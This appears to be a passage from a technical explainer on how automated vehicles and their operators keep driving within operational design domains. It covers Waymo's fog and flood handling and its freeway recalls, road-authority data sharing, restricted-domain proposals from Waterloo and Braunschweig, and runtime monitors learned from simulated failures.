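Waymo has long described its cars as a source of weather information. Waymo (2019) stated that it designed them to detect sudden extreme weather, such as a snowstorm, and to come to a safe stop until conditions improved. Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) explained that the company measures fog by its meteorological optical range, which is essentially the visibility V in the contrast formula from the Tesla case. The post described a range of 500 m as very foggy and said that 1,300 m doesn't look foggy at all. According to the formula, a dark object 200 m away keeps 30% of its contrast in the first case and 63% in the second.

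To get a reference for this number, Waymo fitted some cars with extra weather instruments that help measure the density of fog droplets. It combined data from the cars' normal sensors with readings from dedicated visibility sensors to produce a measure of visibility that a car can calculate while driving. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) adds that the cars also use raindrops on the sensors' windows to classify the weather.

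Drive Pilot likewise treats a decline in its sensors' performance as a sign of fog, but Waymo uses reference instruments to convert the decline into a distance in metres. Using fog's effect on the sensors as the measurement makes a common-cause failure less likely but doesn't rule one out. A car without the reference instruments relies on the earlier calibration, which may not hold in unusual conditions, such as fog mixed with wildfire smoke.

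Waymo combined readings from many cars into a map of San Francisco's fog, detailed enough to show it moving in from the Pacific and clearing later in the morning. The company gave good reasons for not relying on public data alone. Weather stations are mostly at airports, where conditions can differ from those a few miles away. One station south of San Francisco Bay is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, while most of the region's clouds are between 1,500 and 2,500 feet, so it is often above the fog that the cars drive through. Waymo's cars also detected drizzle that the local weather radar missed. A radar beam tilted upwards by half a degree is about 1.5 km above the ground 100 km away, so it can pass over shallow rain.

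By 2025 each car was sharing its weather data with the rest of the fleet in its city, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). The company also said its software could distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road, and would adjust speed and braking when it detected lower traction.

These descriptions come from the company that makes the product, give no error rates, and cover fog, rain, snow and ice rather than standing water. Good fog sensing is little evidence that a system can detect floods. Fog usually covers a wide area, so one car's reading helps predict conditions on the next street. A flood depends on slopes, drains and rain that fell upstream, and it can be deepest after the rain has stopped and the air is clear.

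### How soon and how precisely each source can report

A remote team can use several sources to decide whether to close a road. The figures below are typical values, except the time for sharing data within a fleet, which is a rough assumption.

| Source | Timing | Spatial detail | Weakness for a flooded street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Hours to days ahead | A few kilometres | Can't identify the street |
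| Official flood alert | Ahead of the flood or, as in Atlanta, after it | Part of a county or more | Leaves out small local floods |
| Airport weather station | Minutes to an hour late | One point, often kilometres away | Measures rain, not water on the road |
| Weather radar | About 5 minutes late | About 1 km | Measures rain high above the road |
| Another car in the fleet | Seconds to a minute late | One street | Works only where a car has just been |
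| Roadside gauge or camera | Seconds to minutes late | One spot | Works only where someone has installed it |

The team also takes time to decide. Suppose heavy rain begins at 17:00 and an underpass becomes impassable at 17:15. If the radar shows the rain at 17:05, the staff decide at 17:10 and the cars receive the new map at 17:11, any car heading for the underpass has four minutes to change its route. If the staff wait for an alert that comes at 17:20, the closure is at least five minutes late.

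Reports from other cars are the most precise, but none exists until a first car reaches the flooded street. Suppose Waymo's cars pass a certain street at random, once every 20 minutes on average. The chance that none passes in the first 10 minutes after the street floods is e^(−10/20), or 61%. Fleet-level monitoring can protect the second car and all later ones, but the first needs its own rule for stopping at the water.

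Precautions also reduce the information an operator gets about flooding. If it takes half of its cars off the road before a storm, fewer can get into trouble, but the chance that no car detects the flooded street within 10 minutes rises from 61% to 78%. Once the operator closes a road to the whole fleet, its cars can't detect that the water has drained. To reopen the road, the operator needs another source of information or has to send a car with a human driver to check.

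### What road authorities could supply

From 2021 to 2023, Europe's national road directors funded TM4CAD, a project on how traffic managers could help automated vehicles with this problem. Its starting point, as Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness*, is that equipping a vehicle to measure every attribute in its ODD may be impractical because of cost and engineering. Other parties should therefore measure some attributes and send the values to the vehicle. In Shakeri's membership test, part of the estimate ĉ would then come from outside the car.

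A gauge at a low-lying crossing might transmit "water depth 40 cm", and each automated vehicle would compare that with its own limit, since this depth might stop a small car but not a lorry. The project assigns the decision to the vehicle. Traffic managers would supply information and strategic guidance, but they would not switch automation on or off. One reason to prefer this is that road authorities regularly overestimate or underestimate what the systems can do, which Vreeswijk and colleagues attribute to the lack of public information about their capabilities. Waymo's arrangement is different because the company knows its own cars' limits and can close a road to its whole fleet.

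The project covered four situations: bad weather, roadworks, traffic jams and tunnels. In each, the vehicle receives information about a condition beyond the range of its sensors. A Level 3 vehicle can then hand over to the driver earlier or avoid the handover. A Level 4 vehicle can avoid an emergency stop or choose a safer place for it. In a flood, that might mean stopping on a side street before the water instead of in the last dry lane.

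In a presentation in Finland, TM4CAD (2023) named the reliability of the attribute information as the key question because of its implications for liability. If a broken gauge shows a dry road and a car drives into a flood, the road authority and the manufacturer can each blame the other. A manufacturer could avoid much of this problem by treating a single outside report as grounds for avoiding a road, but never as proof that the road is clear. However, its cars would then avoid a dry road whenever a faulty gauge showed water there.

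### Construction zones and the failure to recognise

A second Waymo recall, in June 2026, involved a failure of detection, unlike what happened in San Antonio. It covered 3,871 vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a person on board. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, in which Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

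Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause resembles what happened in San Antonio. For instance, a car might detect a line of cones but steer through it to avoid a slow vehicle ahead. Better recognition would not help that car, because its software has already detected the cones but gives them too little weight.

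| Event | Did the car detect the condition? | What the car did | What the operator could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | No | Drove past closure signs | The authorities had planned the closures |
| San Antonio, 20 April | Yes, as a possibility | Slowed, then drove in | Not stated |
| Bay Area, 18 May | Possibly not in every case | Drove between cones | Not stated |
| Atlanta, 20 May | Not stated | Drove in and got stuck | No official alert yet |

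An observer at the roadside cannot tell whether a car failed to detect a flood or detected it and drove on. Only the car's records can show which happened, and the fix depends on it. If the car failed to detect the water, it needs better sensing or more training data. If it detected the water and continued, it needs a different rule for what to do next. If the operator learned of the flood too late, the operator needs faster sources of flood information or a lower threshold for closing roads.

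To address the problems in construction zones, Waymo introduced software that recognized the zones better, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and to let remote staff help more when a car enters one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

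The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and is still working on the remedy.

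Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how much the software helped without knowing how many closed lanes the cars met before and after June. But it clearly didn't help enough, and Waymo has gone back to keeping the cars away, as it still does for floods.

### The cost of stopping

On 18 November a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. At about 10:20 a.m., water was pouring out of manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. The car avoided the mistake made in San Antonio, but it made the traffic jam worse. If 900 vehicles an hour arrive at a street that can now carry only 600, the queue grows by five vehicles a minute.

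At about the same time, a passenger elsewhere in the city posted that his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half because of flooded streets. He could no longer reach the company's support line and guessed that too many people were calling. One storm can take many cars outside their ODD at once, so requests for human help arrive together and staff struggle to answer them all. Human drivers also had trouble, and the fire department rescued two people from cars in the floodwater that morning.

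Waymo tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By 10:20, a single car had already pulled over about ten times. The fleet's behaviour was therefore strong evidence of widespread flooding about 40 minutes before the pause. Counting the cars that had stopped for water in the past half hour could have triggered the pause earlier, without any weather data.

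Stopped robotaxis had already disrupted San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed to the cars that appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. Smith has urged SAE International for years to add a minimum standard to its definition of the minimal risk condition, the stable stop required at Level 4. Without one, a company could count a halt in the middle of a junction as a successful response.

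How much a stopped car disrupts traffic depends on where it stops. A car that never leaves the depot blocks nobody, and one that turns into a side street before the flood blocks few people. Stopping at the water's edge, the last opportunity, is the most disruptive option but still far better than driving in. The less disruptive options require earlier information, which is usually less certain.

On the Sunday five days after the Oak Street incident, Waymo announced that it would pause its Bay Area service from 4 am on Monday 23 November because of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). City officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause probably disrupted fewer trips than it would have in a normal week.

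Smith called the pauses in May responsible in the short term, but told Bloomberg that a robotaxi service can't work in the long run if it stops for bad weather, because the rest of the world has to keep functioning. He said that collecting the data would probably take more supervised driving in such conditions. If the cars could reliably stop short of deep water and turn round, as one did in Motor1's example, Waymo could keep using more roads in the rain and stop using them only when a car or a gauge reported a flood.

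## Narrowing the domain while driving, a proposal from the University of Waterloo

Waymo shrinks the permitted area for its whole fleet when a storm is coming. A single car can similarly narrow its domain when one of its components deteriorates. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018), from the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposes a way to do this. It defines a restricted operational domain (ROD) as the part of the ODD in which the car can still function with its remaining capabilities.

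The proposal deals with faults such as a muddy camera, which an ordinary ODD monitor doesn't report because the outside conditions still hold. Other software may detect the mud and stop the car, even if the car could have continued safely at a lower speed. Under the Waterloo proposal, the mud shrinks the permitted domain instead. Shakeri's membership test becomes

COD ∈ ROD(h), where ROD(h) ⊆ ODD

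and h is the current state of the car's components. When everything works, the restricted domain is the whole ODD. After a fault, the car can be outside its permitted conditions although nothing on the road has changed.

### From a fault to a restriction

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski et al., 2020) describes the architecture as two layers, a system layer that drives the car and a supervision layer that checks what the car can still do. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) recounts Colwell and colleagues' example of a sensor failure that reduces the car's detection range. For instance, a lidar's range might fall from 120 m to 60 m while the car is travelling at 100 km/h (numbers invented here for illustration).

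The process starts when the system health monitors report the loss. They must detect the fault, as in the Tesla case, and also report how much performance remains, because the next step depends on it. For example, the system can set a speed if it knows that the lidar's range is 60 m, but not if it knows only that the lidar is degraded.

The ROD manager then works out which conditions to remove from the domain. It needs a record, made during development, of the requirements behind each part of the ODD. If one requirement is that the car must detect a stationary vehicle from at least its own stopping distance, a 60 m detection range breaks that requirement only at speeds where the stopping distance is longer than 60 m. The manager therefore removes those speeds and keeps the rest of the domain.

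The ROD monitor compares the car's current situation with the reduced domain and finds that 100 km/h is now outside it. The system supervisor then selects an operating mode, such as a degraded mode in which the car continues more slowly, or an emergency manoeuvre if the car can no longer drive safely.

Some faults don't require the ODD to be restricted. Ryan Mut of the German Aerospace Center distinguishes the scenarios that a system can handle, which its developer determines, from the ODD, which a third party controls. In Mut's example, the system can handle braking forces of up to 3 kN, but the ODD extends only to 2 kN. A fault that cut the capability to 2.5 kN would reduce the margin without changing the ODD, whereas a fault that cut it to 1.5 kN would require a smaller ODD.

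*Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's thesis on the same concept, reports a proof of concept that brought Waterloo's research vehicle closer to Level 4. A working prototype is good evidence that engineers can build the architecture, but much weaker evidence that the manager will choose the right restriction for a fault nobody has tested.

According to Nolte and colleagues, Colwell and colleagues left feeding the monitoring results into the driving software itself for future work. Without this link, the supervisor can switch the car to another mode, but the driving software may keep planning lane changes that the damaged car can't make.

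### Speed as a graded boundary

The manager can calculate the speed restriction in the lidar example. The car has to be able to stop within the range R at which it detects a stationary obstacle. If it takes a time t to react and brakes at a rate a, the drone formula without the position error gives the highest safe speed:

v = a[√(t² + 2R/a) − t]

If the car takes 1 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s², for example, the highest safe speed with the full 120 m range is 5 × (√49 − 1) = 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. With a 60 m range, it is 5 × (√25 − 1) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A graded boundary rounds these speeds down to a few fixed steps, here multiples of 20 km/h.

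| Lidar range | Highest safe speed | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 123 km/h | 120 km/h |
| 120 m | 108 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 90 m | 91 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 60 m | 72 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 40 m | 56 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 20 m | 36 km/h | 20 km/h |

Halving the range from 120 m to 60 m lowers the permitted speed by only a third. To drive at 100 km/h, a car needs 105 m of range, so an on/off monitor would end the trip when the range fell to 104 m. A graded monitor would instead slow the car to 80 km/h and could hold that speed until the range fell below 72 m. If the range hovered around 72 m, the car would also need hysteresis to avoid switching repeatedly between speeds.

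The lower rows of the table make sense on a city street, but a car doing 20 km/h on a motorway is a hazard. For motorways, the designer has to set a minimum speed, perhaps 60 km/h, below which the car leaves at the next exit or stops on the shoulder.

The car also can't slow to a new limit instantly. If its range drops to 60 m while the car is travelling at 100 km/h, slowing to 72 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 3.9 seconds and 93 m. Over that distance, the car can't stop in time for an obstacle that appears at the edge of its range. Braking at 4 m/s² halves that time and distance but gives the driver behind less time to react.

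Fraunhofer describes the same problem for the gap between two vehicles. German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 50 m at 100 km/h. If the automated car enters conditions that require a stricter safety model, such as snow, a gap that was safe becomes too short. The "time to safety" in Fraunhofer's thresholds is the time the car needs to restore a safe gap.

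Lifting a restriction takes as much design as imposing one. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. When visibility drops, the proposed controller relaxes a requirement by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe, then tightens it again as the water clears. A conventional monitor might instead slow or halt the vehicle whenever visibility fell below a fixed threshold, such as 5 m.

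A limit can also change smoothly. *Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (2022) divides the ODD into fragments called μODDs, so that the car's behaviour can adapt gradually as changing conditions move it from one μODD to another. In the lidar example, a smooth limit would let the car drive at the full 72 km/h instead of 60. But fixed steps are easier to test, because engineers can examine six speeds thoroughly but not every speed in between.

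### Ability and skill graphs

The Waterloo proposal drew on work by Markus Maurer's group at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Maurer argued in 2000 that a vehicle needs a model of itself "in order to react responsibly". By 2015 the group had developed this idea into ability and skill graphs. These graphs divide driving into abilities, link each ability to those it depends on, and give each a measure of quality.

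For example, changing lanes depends on steering and detecting vehicles behind the car, while staying in lane depends on steering and detecting lane markings. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and an ability is only as good as the weakest ability it depends on. If dirt cuts the quality of rear detection to 0.3, the quality of lane changes also falls to 0.3, but staying in lane is unaffected. The software that chooses manoeuvres can read this from the graph and keep the car in its lane.

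Nolte and colleagues, from Maurer's group, object to treating monitoring as an extra layer on top of the driving software. Another design they discuss has a normal channel and a supervisor channel, and can apparently only switch between normal and degraded driving. In their approach, the planner starts with every manoeuvre the car is designed to perform, excludes those that are too risky in the surroundings or that the car currently can't perform, and chooses from the rest.

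In the Waterloo example, two automated cars are at a junction. Each has one blind side and is due to go straight on. The first car can't detect anything behind it. It can still cross the junction, but it should avoid braking hard because an undetected vehicle may be following closely. The second car can't detect anything to its left, where one arm of the junction lies, so its only acceptable action is to stop. A table that gave a single restriction for "one side blind" would be too strict for the first car or too lenient for the second.

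Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that building the monitoring into the planner has a weakness. A decision about a manoeuvre can take seconds, and a critical error may need a much faster response. They therefore accept that the car may also need a separate, redundant fallback layer. This brings the two groups' positions close together, since a planner that stays within the restricted domain and a supervisor that can override it would do different jobs.

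A manufacturer could duplicate every sensor, computer and actuator so that no single failure reduced what the car can do. Nolte and colleagues consider this unlikely because of its cost and the physical limits of sensors. A fully duplicated car would also still have to monitor its ODD, because conditions such as fog could take it outside that domain.

### When faults combine

The first car at the junction also shows that a fault at the rear can limit how fast a car can safely drive forward. Suppose it should brake at no more than 2 m/s² because it cannot sense what is behind it. With the full 120 m of lidar range in front, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed of 2 × (√121 − 1) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A car with good rear sensors but only 60 m of range in front has the same limit.

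A manager that looked up each fault separately and applied the lower limit would still allow 72 km/h if both occurred together. At that speed, a car braking at 2 m/s² needs 120 m to stop but can detect an obstacle only 60 m ahead. It would hit the obstacle at about 56 km/h, unless it braked hard and risked a collision from behind. The correct limit is 49 km/h, which the manager can find only by including both faults in the same calculation.

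A formula gives the speed restriction, but engineers have to use tests or analysis to justify each entry for other restrictions, such as whether a car with a weak side camera may turn left across traffic. If a car has ten components that can each be healthy, degraded or dead, there are 20 single faults, 180 pairs and 59,049 combinations in total, including the one in which everything works, and no company will test them all. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes a similar disagreement among earlier researchers. One approach defines degraded operation with a full list of constraints on what the system may do. Another uses a utility function instead, on the grounds that such a list is too hard to compile.

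A sensible default is to allow continued driving only for faults and combinations of faults that engineers have analysed, and to stop for all others. This keeps much of the benefit if single faults are the most common. But combined faults may be more common than they seem, because one cause can degrade several components. Heavy rain reduces both the lidar's range and the tyres' grip, so a manager that treats these as unrelated faults will greatly underestimate how often they occur together.

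In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) show how a summary score can hide such problems. They rate each sensor's contribution q from 0 to 1 and combine two sensors as 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). With invented ratings of 0.8 for a camera and 0.7 for a lidar, the combined score is 0.94. Without the lidar it is still 0.8, which looks like a modest loss even if the lidar was the only sensor covering the rear. They therefore add a second check for each direction around the car. They also warn that their formula does not give a probability and that designers must model shared causes separately.

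The Waterloo proposal makes the car's response to a fault part of the hardware design. A car that only has to stop needs less working equipment after a fault than one that has to continue at reduced speed. Restricted operation preserves more of the car's service, but the company may have to buy extra sensors or computers that matter only after a failure.

Brettin and colleagues study cars that a remote operator can drive, for instance through a construction zone that the automated system can't handle. If the radio link fails there, neither the operator nor the system may be able to stop the car safely. They propose limiting remote driving to conditions in which a dedicated on-board system can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers found that simply braking in a straight line on an urban road could be unsafe when another vehicle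 was following.

The same rule would be a useful addition to the Waterloo proposal, which works out what a car can do with its remaining sensors. The next failure could still leave the car unable to stop safely. Under the rule, the manager would permit a condition only if the car could also stop safely there after one more plausible fault. This would shrink the domain further but make combined faults less dangerous.

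### Finding the limits by testing

Engineers need test results to determine how much a condition or a fault reduces performance. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022), another Waterloo thesis, shows how to obtain them for weather and light. Sun tested two camera-based driving programs in a simulator, on a straight road and at a T-junction. One turned each image directly into driving commands, while the other first estimated explicit facts about the scene. The conditions included light, medium and heavy cloud, rain and fog, as well as sunset and night. By comparing the results with a numerical safety specification, engineers can define the ODD as a measured region instead of a list of words.

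On the road, the monitor in Sun's design uses the failure rates from testing as starting probabilities in a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain events depend on one another. It then updates these probabilities with live observations, which is meant to make warnings more accurate. If the program failed often in heavy fog during testing, the monitor needs less additional evidence to issue a warning in those conditions.

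One version of the monitor works without a detailed map, and the other compares the lane markings and landmarks that the car detects with those in the map. The measured difference depends on how far ahead the monitor looks. For instance, if the estimated lane is 0.2 m too far to the left and points 1 degree further left than the map's, the two differ by about 0.4 m at a distance of 10 m and 0.7 m at 30 m. Looking further ahead reveals small errors in direction sooner, but the camera's estimate also tends to be worse at longer distances. Sun tested the map-based monitor on data from real operation and in a simulated town where certain areas counted as outside the ODD.

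Sun's tests map weather and light to performance, whereas the ROD manager needs a map from component faults to permitted conditions. An engineer could build part of that map by repeating the same tests with the lidar's range cut to 60 m or one camera switched off.

### Adjusting confidence in a valet-parking system

A learned detector's estimate of its own uncertainty can also mean different things in different conditions. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) tried to account for this in an automated parking system. The car must not hit a pedestrian while moving, so they focused on the object detector.

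The Waterloo researchers began with an ability graph, similar to those of Maurer's group, that linked "detect obstacle" to weather, sun angle, lighting and the type of car park. They then used a hazard analysis to trace how the car might hit a pedestrian hidden by another object, and which measurable conditions would contribute. The analysis gave numerical categories for these conditions, such as heavy rain (at least 0.77 cm an hour) and the densest fog (visibility below 60 m). They turned the resulting tree of causes into a Bayesian network. Experts supplied the initial probabilities, which simulation data could later refine.

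The network combines the current conditions with evidence about the training data, the tests and the detector's uncertainty. The system estimates this uncertainty by running the detector several times on the same input with different parts randomly switched off. If the results vary a lot, the uncertainty is high.

An invented example shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 in 1,000 cases in dry weather and 1 in 50 in heavy rain. In either weather, it reports low uncertainty in 90% of the cases where it detects the pedestrian and 30% of the cases where it misses. By Bayes' theorem, when the detector reports low uncertainty, the chance that it has missed a pedestrian is about 1 in 3,000 in dry weather but 1 in 150 in heavy rain. If the designers accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, the car can rely on a low-uncertainty result in dry weather but has to slow down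 or require stronger evidence in heavy rain.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated their method in a driving simulator, with a script that changed the weather during the run. The network calculated a confidence value from the weather, road type and speed as the car drove. The researchers did not report how well these values predicted the detector's mistakes, so the demonstration shows that the calculation can run during a drive but not that it makes the car safer. The network also appears to have received the weather directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate it, possibly with the same camera that the detector uses.

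They also used simulation data to refine the limits of the ODD automatically, but some of the resulting rules are implausible. For one combination of light, sun and visibility, the rules place the car inside its ODD up to about 44 km/h and outside it above that speed. Another rule places it inside again above 57 km/h, provided the rain does not exceed 1.84 cm an hour. Even if only the speeds between those two limits are excluded, a car doing 50 km/h could return to its ODD by accelerating to 60, which is far too fast for a car park.

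The decision tree algorithm that produced the rules divides the simulated runs according to how well the divisions fit the data, without accounting for how braking or fog works. With too few runs at some speeds, it can easily produce a limit that is only due to chance. Engineers could guard against this by rejecting any rule under which a higher speed, heavier rain or poorer visibility brings the car back into its ODD.

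## Learning a monitor from simulated failures

The valet-parking researchers started with conditions that experts had listed and used simulation to adjust the limits. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) presents a framework that doesn't need such a list. It is for systems with a learned component that engineers can run but can't usefully inspect. The engineers specify only what the system must achieve, such as never hitting anything. They then simulate the system in many situations, record where it fails, and train a monitor to predict those failures from quantities the vehicle can measure while driving.

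The term ODD has a slightly different meaning here. SAE International's definition refers to the conditions for which designers intended the system, whereas the framework refers to those in which the system actually meets its safety requirement. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis that applies a variant of the framework, restates the definition. Let σ be the sequence of observations so far, φ the safety requirement and d a number of time steps. Then

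σ ∈ ODD ⟺ every run that produces σ satisfies φ for every possible continuation of d steps

"Every run" matters because different situations can produce the same observations. If black ice and wet asphalt give identical readings and the system fails on ice, then wet asphalt with those readings is outside the ODD too. "Every possible continuation" is even stricter because, as Cluitmans points out, a situation is outside the ODD even if only 0.1% of its continuations end in a violation. A perfect monitor would therefore raise an alarm in much ordinary traffic. In practice, engineers train a monitor on the violations that actually happen in simulation and judge it by its error rates.

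### From simulated runs to a decision tree

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes the main steps using TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the line, and a controller steers by that estimate. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the line in 10 seconds and stay there.

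The engineers describe the possible situations in Scenic, a programming language for generating random scenes. For TaxiNet, the program varied the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, added rain to a third of the runs, and started the aircraft up to 8 m to the side of the centerline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The sampling software can cover these ranges evenly or concentrate on conditions where earlier runs nearly failed. The second approach finds failures sooner, but it also makes them more common in the data than on a real runway.

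A simulator records quantities that no aircraft could measure, so the engineers reduce each recording to those that will be available and reliable in operation. Torfah and colleagues suggest that a monitor for TaxiNet might use the weather and the time of day but leave out the camera images and the network's output, which may be unreliable in the situations where the monitor is needed.

Next, the engineers cut the recordings into short windows and label each one by what happened afterwards. For TaxiNet, they skipped the 5 time steps after a window, then labelled the window safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of the next 10 steps. Skipping 5 steps teaches the monitor to warn early enough for someone to respond, and requiring only 8 of 10 means that a brief deviation doesn't make a window unsafe.

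These labelled windows could train almost any classifier. Torfah and colleagues and Cluitmans chose a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that people can read. Cluitmans's software picks the question that most reduces Gini impurity, which is roughly the chance that two randomly drawn windows have different labels. If 20 of 100 windows end in a violation, the impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the question "is the obstacle closer than 5 m?" separates 25 windows with 18 violations from 75 windows with 2, the average impurity falls to 0.14. The software then repeats the process within each group.

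The engineers can also give missed exits more weight than false alarms. If a final group contains 30 dangerous windows and 70 safe ones, a tree that weights both errors equally will treat the whole group as safe. If a missed exit counts as much as five false alarms, the tree will raise an alarm, because 30 × 5 is more than 70. Torfah and colleagues weighted missed exits more heavily and accepted more false alarms so that the monitor would miss fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway.

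### Conditions that only the simulator records

Torfah and colleagues trained their TaxiNet monitors on 500 simulations. The first monitor's only inputs were the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised most of its alarms in clear weather between noon and 6 pm, when the aircraft's own shadow apparently disrupted the network's estimates. The monitor did not measure the shadow, but a clear afternoon sky was a good proxy for it. It raised far fewer alarms on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow.

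In many simulations, the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it. Black skid marks covered the white centreline there, and none of the monitor's inputs indicated skid marks, so more training data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. The researchers added skid marks as an input, using windows of 10 time steps. The new monitor switched to a backup controller after 10 steps of skid marks and switched back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed them. The researchers give no error rates for either monitor, so it isn't clear how many runway departures the new one still missed.

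A simulator can report skid marks exactly, but a real aircraft would need another way to find them. A recent survey of the runway would be safer than a detector that used the same camera as TaxiNet, because that detector might fail in the same places.

The value of a proxy depends on how well it separates dangerous cases from harmless ones that otherwise look the same. Suppose a wet-looking road near freezing is icy 5% of the time, and a system violates its safety requirement in 60% of cases on ice but only 1% on water. A monitor that can't distinguish them can at best report the average risk of about 4% for both. Suppose the car also has a road-temperature sensor that reads below zero on 90% of icy stretches and 10% of merely wet ones. The risk is then about 20% when the sensor reads below zero and 1.3% when it doesn't. If the car slows down whenever the estimated risk exceeds 5%, it never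 slows for ice without the sensor, but slows on 90% of icy stretches with it.

### Testing the monitor on new runs

Torfah and Seshia combine this kind of training with conformance testing, which compares the monitor's verdicts with what happens in new simulations. The engineers add each disagreement, called a counterexample, to the training data, then train a new monitor and test again until the results are good enough or stop improving.

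Torfah and Seshia evaluated their framework on a driving task, and Cluitmans tried a variant on three simpler tasks in which a moving car must not hit a parked car. The monitor received five quantities: the distances to the parked car from the front left and front right of the moving car, the rate at which each distance changed, and the steering angle. The decision tree used half a second of readings to predict whether the cars would collide one second later. If it raised an alarm, the car braked. Each of the 50 rounds of refinement used 2,000 new simulations.

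| Scenario | Runs with an alarm | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cars collide if they share a lane, otherwise never | Stable | None |
| Both cars start at random places in their lanes | Stable | Almost none after about 20 rounds |
| Car pulls out from behind the parked car | Close to 100% in some later rounds | Few |

The first scenario only checked that the software worked, because the monitor's inputs included whether the cars shared a lane, and the tree needed to test only that. In the second, the tree grew by about 70 nodes in round 19, which probably explains why collisions almost stopped soon afterwards. In every collision in that scenario, the alarm came late or not at all, so braking prevented a collision whenever the monitor gave at least a second's warning.

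In the third scenario, the monitor became so sensitive that it stopped the car in almost every run. By the later rounds, it was hardly better than a monitor that always raises an alarm, which prevents every collision but never lets the car complete a trip. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting (the tree had adapted too closely to the collisions in its training data) and suggests that the monitors from the early rounds were better overall. More refinement can therefore make a monitor worse, and engineers have to track alarms as well as collisions to notice.

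False alarms are hard to count in such a test. After a correct alarm the car brakes and doesn't collide, so the recording looks the same as after a false one. To tell them apart, engineers have to rerun the same situation without the monitor. Cluitmans couldn't do this because a car that stopped early used fewer random numbers, which changed every scene that followed. The thesis therefore gives the share of runs with any alarm, correct or false. Giving each scene its own fixed sequence of random numbers would probably solve the problem.

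The simulator can also produce wrong labels. In the simulator Cluitmans used, cars pass through each other, so a window in which they already overlapped could be labeled safe if they had separated a second later. Cluitmans fixed this by making the moving car stop on contact.

One second of warning is enough only at fairly low speeds. A car that brakes immediately at 6 m/s² can stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in one second only if it is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) or less. On a motorway, the monitor would have to predict several seconds further ahead, when other drivers have had more time to do something unexpected.

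### Cautious monitors

A decision tree that only answers yes or no can't distinguish a 0.1% risk of collision from a 60% risk, although the two call for very different responses. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, have the monitor estimate a probability instead. They define the risk r(π) as the chance that the system will violate its safety requirement within a set number of steps, given everything that has happened so far, π. The monitor has only the observations, τ. The ideal monitor is the one with the smallest average squared error, which is the expected risk given those observations:

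M*(τ) = E[r(π) | τ]

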